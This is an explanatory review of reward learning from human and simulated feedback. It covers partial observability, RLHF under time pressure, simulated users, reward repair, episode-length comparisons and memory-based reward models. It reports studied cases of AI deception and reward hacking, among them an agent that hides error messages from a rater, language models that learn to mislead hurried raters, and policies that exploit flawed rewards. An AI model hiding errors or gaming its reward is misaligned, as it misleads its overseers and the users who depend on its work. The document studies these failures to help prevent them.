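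*When Your AIs Deceive You* analyses such cases mathematically. Let $G$ be the true total reward of an episode, and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the total that the rater expects after seeing only part of it. The rater's two possible errors are

$$E^+ = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G) \qquad\qquad E^- = \max(0,\, G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

$E^+$ measures how much the rater overestimates the episode, and $E^-$ how much the rater underestimates it. The paper uses them to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

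- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy looks better to the rater than the reference policy does, and the rater overestimates it more on average.
- **Overjustification:** the policy earns less true reward than the reference policy, and the rater underestimates it less on average. The policy gives up reward to make its good work visible.

The robot hand is an example of deceptive inflation, which requires only that the rater forms a false belief and the policy looks better as a result. The robot does not have to intend to deceive anyone.

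Training on such a rater's comparisons favours the policy that looks best. The paper proves that if this policy looks better than the truly best policy but is actually worse, it must show at least one of the two failures relative to the best policy. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

The reason is that the average of $G_{\text{obs}} - G$ equals the average overestimation, $E^+$, minus the average underestimation, $E^-$. Moving from the best policy to the one that looks best raises the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers the average of $G$. The difference between them therefore grows, so overestimation must increase, underestimation must decrease, or both.

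In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the rater, who reads only a log. Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 10, a visible error −5, and a hidden error −6 because it is harder to fix. If the log shows nothing, the rater thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent never tried, which is worth 0, and a 10% chance that it hid an error.

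| Policy | True average | Average the rater expects |
|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Hide errors | 2.0 | 4.7 |

Training on this rater's comparisons teaches the agent to hide errors. With these numbers, the rater would prefer a log that shows errors only if they were more than 83% sure that an empty log means a hidden error.

A rater who is too suspicious can cause overjustification. Suppose a quiet installation that works is worth 10, and the same installation with a long log that nobody wants to read is worth 8. If the rater thinks there is only a 50% chance that a quiet agent installed anything, the quiet installation looks worth 5, so the agent learns to produce the long log.

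If developers know what raters believe when they see each log, they can account for those beliefs. In small tests, this led to the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary learning did not. But real beliefs are hard to specify and differ from person to person. Even perfect knowledge of them may not be enough, because if two different events produce the same log, a rater's choices between logs cannot show how much each event is worth.

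Liang and colleagues distinguish this problem from the one they study, in which the rater mispredicts what will happen after the interaction. A second camera would have shown what the robot hand was doing, but no view of a shopping conversation would show the rater whether the television has 8K resolution. The dishwasher case combines the two problems, because the customer saw the result of the purchase but not the cheaper alternative.

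### Raters under time pressure

Raters may also lack time to check the work they are judging. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. Training made people approve the model's work more often but barely made it more correct. Their rate of accepting wrong work rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

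Other researchers later examined the code and argued that flaws in the training set-up explained much of this. The software had cut the texts from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500, so the model often lacked the information it needed to answer correctly. The reward model received none of the text and could score answers only on how convincing they sounded. The researchers then gave both models the full text and used a newer language model that reasoned before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy to about 70%, and they found no reward hacking.

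The critics repeated only one of the three training setups and did not test the result on people. The original team replied that it had withheld the text from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to read it. The original experiment still shows that a model trained this way can mislead people, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training has the same effect when the models have the information they need.

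### How far to trust simulated customers

The shopping experiment has a different weakness, since a language model played the customers whose feedback trained the assistants. Liang and colleagues checked this model against people in ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each. Its choice of shop matched the majority's in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. But with only ten scenarios, a model that agreed with the majority 74% of the time would still match all ten about once in 20 tries. Comparing the model with the majority also hides how much people disagreed.

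Larger studies have found systematic differences between simulated and real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The simulated users were too cooperative, showed too little frustration and gave more positive feedback. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that changing only the language model that played the customer shifted an agent's success rate on retail tasks by nearly 9 percentage points.

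Judging whether a user will be satisfied can be harder still. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four language models could predict which parts of a personalised research report its user would like. The models did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

These differences matter for training as well as testing. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that most work on training assistants with simulated users relies on language models to play the users, although several studies have found that these models imitate people poorly.

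If the simulated customers believe claims too readily, the simulations could exaggerate the harm from immediate feedback, because a false claim would win more comparisons than it would with real people. This can't explain the whole effect, since real customers were also misled and returned most of what they bought from the assistant trained on immediate feedback. The simulated effect sizes may still not carry over to people, and nobody in this study trained an assistant on human feedback.

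Simulated outcomes are probably most reliable for shopping advice, where success depends mainly on one fact and a price. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when advice has complex, long-term effects. Their course-advice experiment largely avoids this difficulty because they judge a course by listed features, such as a certificate or access to a mentor. The course's effect on a student's chances of finding work would take far longer to observe and be much harder to simulate.

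## Comparing whole episodes instead of clips

A rater who watches a complete episode does not have to guess what happens after a clip ends, and nobody has to simulate the outcome, as was done in the shopping experiment. If a robot cleans the kitchen five times and never reaches the bedroom, the rater can see that. But whole episodes take longer to watch, and a single answer about a long episode gives little information about which steps were good.

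*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses comparisons of whole episodes to correct rewards written by hand. Such a reward may need changes in only a few places, even if a policy trained on it behaves very badly. For example, self-driving cars trained on a seemingly sensible reward for the average speed of traffic can learn to block an on-ramp, which keeps highway traffic fast by keeping other cars off the highway.

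### How the repair works

The method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the hand-written reward and adds a learned correction $g$ to it at every step:

$$r_{\text{repaired}} = r_{\text{written}} + g$$

Each round has four stages:

1. A policy trains on the repaired reward. In the first round $g$ is 0, so the policy trains on the hand-written reward and exploits its faults.
2. The software records $k$ episodes of this policy and $k$ episodes of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
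3. A rater compares every episode in the first group with every episode in the second, which gives $k^2$ comparisons.
4. The software fits a new correction to all the comparisons collected so far.

Suppose the hand-written reward gives the policy's episode a total of 10 and the reference episode a total of 3, but the rater prefers the reference episode. The correction could either lower the first total or raise the second. The method favours lowering the first, by adding two penalties to the usual cross-entropy loss:

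$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2$$

Here $g(\tau)$ is the total correction to the reward over episode $\tau$. $D^+$ contains the comparisons that the hand-written reward ranks correctly, and the first penalty discourages any change to the reward of either episode. $D^-$ contains those it ranks wrongly, and the second penalty discourages changes to the reward of the preferred episode. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as correctly ranked comparisons accumulate, so the penalties matter less in later rounds.

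A small example shows how this can save comparisons. An agent chooses one of four destinations, and the reference policy always goes to B.

| Destination | Hand-written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 9 |
| D | 2 | 12 |

The first policy goes to A. The rater prefers B, so the correction lowers the reward for A below 3. The next policy goes to C, which is better than B. The rater prefers C to B and the hand-written reward now ranks them the same way, so the method makes no further corrections and never tries D. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give similar examples of both outcomes. They also prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, provided that raters judge by regret without errors and compare every possible pair of episodes from the two policies.

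### Four tasks and their results

The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks with known faults in the hand-written reward.

| Task | What the policy learns from the hand-written reward | Steps per episode | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Keeps strict lockdowns even when infections are low | 192 | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin to a patient with diabetes | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 5,760 | 1,521 |
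| Controlling self-driving cars | Blocks the on-ramp | 300 | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes in a small grid | Stays at a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered | 100 | 361 |

After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced much better policies than any alternative in three of the four tasks. In the traffic task, the policies matched those trained on a reward model learned from scratch. By the end of training, the method matched or beat all the alternatives in every task, and its policies did better than the reference policies. The researchers later increased the runs per method from three to nine. In every task except traffic, the method then had a statistically significant lead over each alternative in at least one round.

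Performance hardly changed when the researchers replaced the reference policy with a randomly initialised one. The hand-written reward mattered more. When they started from a random reward in the tomato task, the method did not reach near-optimal performance.

The repaired rewards also worked for training new policies from scratch, which the frozen reward models in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye did not. The new policies did nearly as well as possible in the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks, but in the insulin task performance got worse when training continued for much longer than it had during the repair.

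These results support repairing a mostly correct reward, but they do not show that whole episodes are better than clips, because the researchers did not test the method with clips. A program supplied all the labels by comparing the episodes' total true rewards, with errors following the Bradley-Terry formula. Performance fell when the researchers doubled the noise in the tomato task.

The labels also depended less on the ends of episodes than the term "whole episode" suggests. The program applied a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward at the end of a 300-step traffic episode counted about 5% as much as one at the start. In the insulin task, the researchers split each episode into three parts of 1,920 steps to save memory, and the first 460 steps of each part carried 99% of the weight.

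### Poor coverage with whole episodes

Watching complete episodes did not prevent reward hacking in the tomato task. When the researchers trained a reward model from scratch, the early comparisons showed that visiting more tomatoes was better. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward model gave a reward whenever the agent entered a square with a tomato, although the true reward counted only the first visit. The policy then stayed at one tomato.

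Further comparisons sometimes improved the policy and sometimes made it worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say the reward model did not distinguish visiting a tomato from the goal of visiting them all. The repair method had an easier problem because the hand-written reward already counted first visits correctly, so the method only had to remove the reward for the sprinkler.

Another alternative was to learn a correction with the ordinary loss, comparing only complete episodes of the current policy. These episodes covered only a small part of the task because the policy headed for the sprinkler. The preferred episodes visited more of the three tomatoes on the way. The correction raised the reward for that part of the grid, so the next policy went there again and never explored the tomatoes in the upper half.

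The choice of loss mattered too. The reference policy watered only three tomatoes, but its episodes usually won the comparisons at first because the other policy stayed at the sprinkler. Without the two penalties, the correction raised the reward for everything the reference policy did, and the agent learned to copy it instead of looking for more tomatoes.

### Why the researchers avoided clips

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose whole episodes because they wanted realistic synthetic labels. Calculating regret for clips required too much computation in tasks with continuous states and actions, and labelling clips by partial return would have assumed a rule that people do not seem to follow.

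This choice does not matter for whole episodes if they start and end in the same situation and chance plays no part. Suppose the best possible total from the start is 10, and two episodes earn 7 and 4. Their regrets are 3 and 6, so the first episode is better by 3 whether we compare total reward or regret. The argument does not fully cover the insulin task, because a part taken from the middle of an episode can start in a different situation from the part it is compared with.

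Clips would have made credit assignment easier. Comparing two 300-step traffic episodes gives one answer, whereas cutting both into 25-step clips gives 12 pairs and up to 12 answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that harder credit assignment caused the noise in their results, but they did not test this by repeating the experiments with clips.

### Fewer comparisons, but more time for each

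Earlier work with whole episodes needed few comparisons. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) trained policies to drive a simulated car out of a valley and to choose doses of a cancer drug. In each round, the rater compared a new episode with the best one so far. After about 15 comparisons, the policies did as well as those from a method that started with an expert's demonstration.

Christiano and colleagues later estimated that they had collected about 100 times as many comparisons as this earlier work but used less than ten times as much human time. This implies that comparing whole episodes takes more than ten times as long as comparing clips. At three to five seconds per pair of clips, a whole-episode comparison would take at least 30 to 50 seconds. However, a program played the expert in the 2012 experiments, so the estimate does not come from timing two groups of raters.

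The difference can be much larger in a long game. Watching two five-minute Atari games one after the other takes ten minutes, so the five hours that raters spent on 5,500 clip comparisons would allow only 30 comparisons of whole games. Raters would watch about the same amount of footage, but the reward model would get far fewer answers to learn from.

Nor do the small numbers from 2012 show that a whole-episode comparison always contains much more information. The tasks were simple, and the software chose which behaviour to show next so that the answer would be useful. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, reported similar results with a newer method:

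| Task | Steps per episode | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Up to 3,000 | 2 |
| Riding a bicycle | Up to 30,000 | 15 |
| Moving through a grid of 25 squares | 300 | 30 |

The number of comparisons needed depended more on the task and how the software described an episode than on the episode's length. In the pole task, nine numbers were enough to describe an episode. In the grid task, the software recorded how long the agent spent in each square but not which squares were adjacent. Akrour and colleagues attribute the slower learning in the grid to this missing information.

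An earlier method by Wilson and colleagues, which used short demonstrations, needed about 15 comparisons for the pole and 20 for the bicycle. But Akrour and colleagues attribute their advantage on the bicycle to their method having fewer quantities to learn, not to the longer episodes. They also warn that long demonstrations make ranking errors more likely. A user who dislikes a long performance often dislikes only one or two parts of it, so they suggest that a robot could ask whether the user disliked its dancing or its running.

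### Clips of 1 to 20 steps

In their grid simulations, Knox and colleagues isolated some of the effect of clip length by changing it while keeping the number of comparisons the same. They tested datasets of 3 to 3,000 comparisons and counted how many tasks ended with a near-optimal policy. Longer clips helped less when both the labels and the learning method used regret than they did under partial return.

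| Labels | Correlation of clip length with success: partial return | Correlation of clip length with success: regret |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| With random errors | 0.51 | 0.47 |

The correlation of 0.25 was not statistically significant. The correlation of 0.47 was, but the improvement was too small to see clearly in the plots. With error-free labels, regret worked better than partial return for clips of up to six steps, and the two did about equally well at 20 steps. This is probably because regret already accounts for what can happen after a clip.

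These simulations favour long clips in two ways. A program can judge 20 steps as quickly and accurately as one, while a person needs more time for a longer clip and may forget how it began. Longer clips also showed more behaviour for the same number of comparisons. The results therefore show how much longer clips help per comparison, but not per hour of human work.

The rewards were also simple sums of a few features, which makes credit assignment much easier than it is for a neural network that has to find the important events in images.

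### Fetch the key, then open the door

Even unlimited comparisons of whole episodes can fail if the reward model scores each moment separately. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 only if it reaches a door after fetching a key. The reward model's input includes the agent's position but not whether the agent has the key. The model assigns a score of $k$ for reaching the key, $d$ for reaching the door and 0 for everything else.

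| Episode | True reward | Learned total |
|---|---|---|
| Key, then door | 1 | $k + d$ |
| Door, then key | 0 | $k + d$ |
| Key only | 0 | $k$ |
| Door only | 0 | $d$ |

The first two episodes contain the same moments in a different order, so their learned totals are equal whatever $k$ and $d$ are. A rater who sees both episodes will always prefer the first, but the reward model can only predict a tie. More raters, longer footage or a larger network would not change this as long as the network still scores positions one at a time.

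The other comparisons can make the problem worse. The reward model ranks the first episode above "key only" only if $d$ is positive, and above "door only" only if $k$ is positive. If both scores are 1, an agent can ignore the key and stand at the door for ten steps, which earns a learned total of 10 and a true reward of 0.

The simplest remedy is to include in the reward model's input whether the agent is holding the key, so that the model can reward the agent only for being at the door with the key. If the designers don't know which past event matters, or can't add it to the input, the reward model needs a memory of earlier events.

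### Reward models with memory

Christiano and colleagues already mentioned in 2017 that a reward could depend on everything observed so far, and suggested a recurrent network for such cases. A recurrent network carries information forward from one step to the next. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, tested this idea on tasks where the reward depends on earlier events. Their reward models have the form

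$$h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t), \qquad r_t = R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ is the action and $h_t$ is the memory. The function $\delta$ updates the memory after each step, and $R$ uses the new memory to calculate the reward. In the key example, the memory can start at 0 and change to 1 when the agent reaches the key. $R$ then gives a reward at the door only if the memory is 1.

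One of their tasks was almost the same as this example. An agent had to enter a key zone before it could earn rewards in a treasure zone, and the input contained only the agent's position. The mean squared error in predicting an episode's total reward was 7.76 without memory and 0.39 with the researchers' main memory model. That model's memory held two numbers, which clearly separated having the key from not having it when plotted.

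The policy needs this information too, because an agent at the same position should head for the treasure if it has the key and for the key if it does not. Early and colleagues therefore gave the reward model's memory to the policy as an extra input. Even agents that received the true reward did poorly without information about the past.

In a harder task, a spacecraft had to land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover. Of the three memory models, only the main one reliably produced policies that learned to hover. These policies outperformed policies trained with the true reward and hidden information. The researchers suggest that the learned memory and reward were easier to learn from.

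This work shows that a reward model can learn what to remember, but the labels were more informative than comparisons. A program gave each whole episode a numerical score, and the researchers did not test human labels. They also knew in advance that a memory of two numbers was enough.

*Preference Transformer* (2023) applied a similar idea to comparisons. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, scores each step using the earlier steps of the same clip. A second part of the network gives every step a weight, and the predicted preference depends on the weighted totals:

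$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t w_t^{(1)} r_t^{(1)} - \sum_t w_t^{(2)} r_t^{(2)}\Big)$$

Clip length still matters when a reward model has memory. If the agent fetched the key a minute before a two-second clip begins, the model's memory starts empty and nothing in the clip shows that the key was fetched. To learn "key, then door" from comparisons, the model must be able to connect the two events, and it needs either footage of both or some other record of the first.

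### Which steps decided the judgement

Weights can also make credit assignment easier in long episodes. A comparison affects the score of a step with a weight of 0.5 fifty times as strongly as that of a step with a weight of 0.01, instead of affecting every step equally. If the network gives the decisive step a high weight, it can learn from that step without also rewarding hundreds of irrelevant ones.

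But raters judge the whole episode, so we can check only the weighted total against their answers. A network can predict those answers well while giving high weights to steps that merely tend to accompany success. The weights are guesses about what raters based their judgements on, unless raters also point out the steps that mattered.

Recent work on language models uses the same principle. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting Scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) compares the tokens of two responses and gives more weight to those that correspond in meaning. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) divides a response into short, meaningful passages and learns a score for each. It learns these scores from comparisons of complete responses, so people do not have to judge every passage.

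Another result suggests that much of a response may add little to the training signal. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) cut off the ends of responses in existing sets of comparisons but kept the original preferences. Models trained on the first half of each response, or even less, often performed as well as models trained on the full text, and sometimes better. This held for both reward models and language models trained directly on comparisons.

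This implies that the useful differences between responses in these datasets often appear early. The opening of a response may already show whether it answers the question, refuses or misunderstands it, and the tone often stays the same to the end. Keeping the rest can then add more text that credit must be spread across, without adding much information about the preference.

Raters may still need to read whole responses, because the original preferences came from comparisons of complete responses. Endings can also matter. If two proofs differ only in a mistake on the last line, cutting them in half removes the difference. A model trained on truncated responses could do well on typical questions and still learn nothing about that kind of mistake.

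### Long coding tasks

Software can also look right in parts and fail as a whole. In SpecBench, a benchmark of long coding tasks from May 2026, the gap between passing the visible checks and working as a whole grew with the size of the task. SpecBench uses a test suite as its reward, not a model learned from comparisons, so errors in a learned reward cannot explain the gap. The gap may grow because the parts of a larger program can interact in many more ways. Testing each feature on its own can miss a fault that appears only when two features run together, and the number of possible pairs rises from 45 with ten features to 4,950 with 100.
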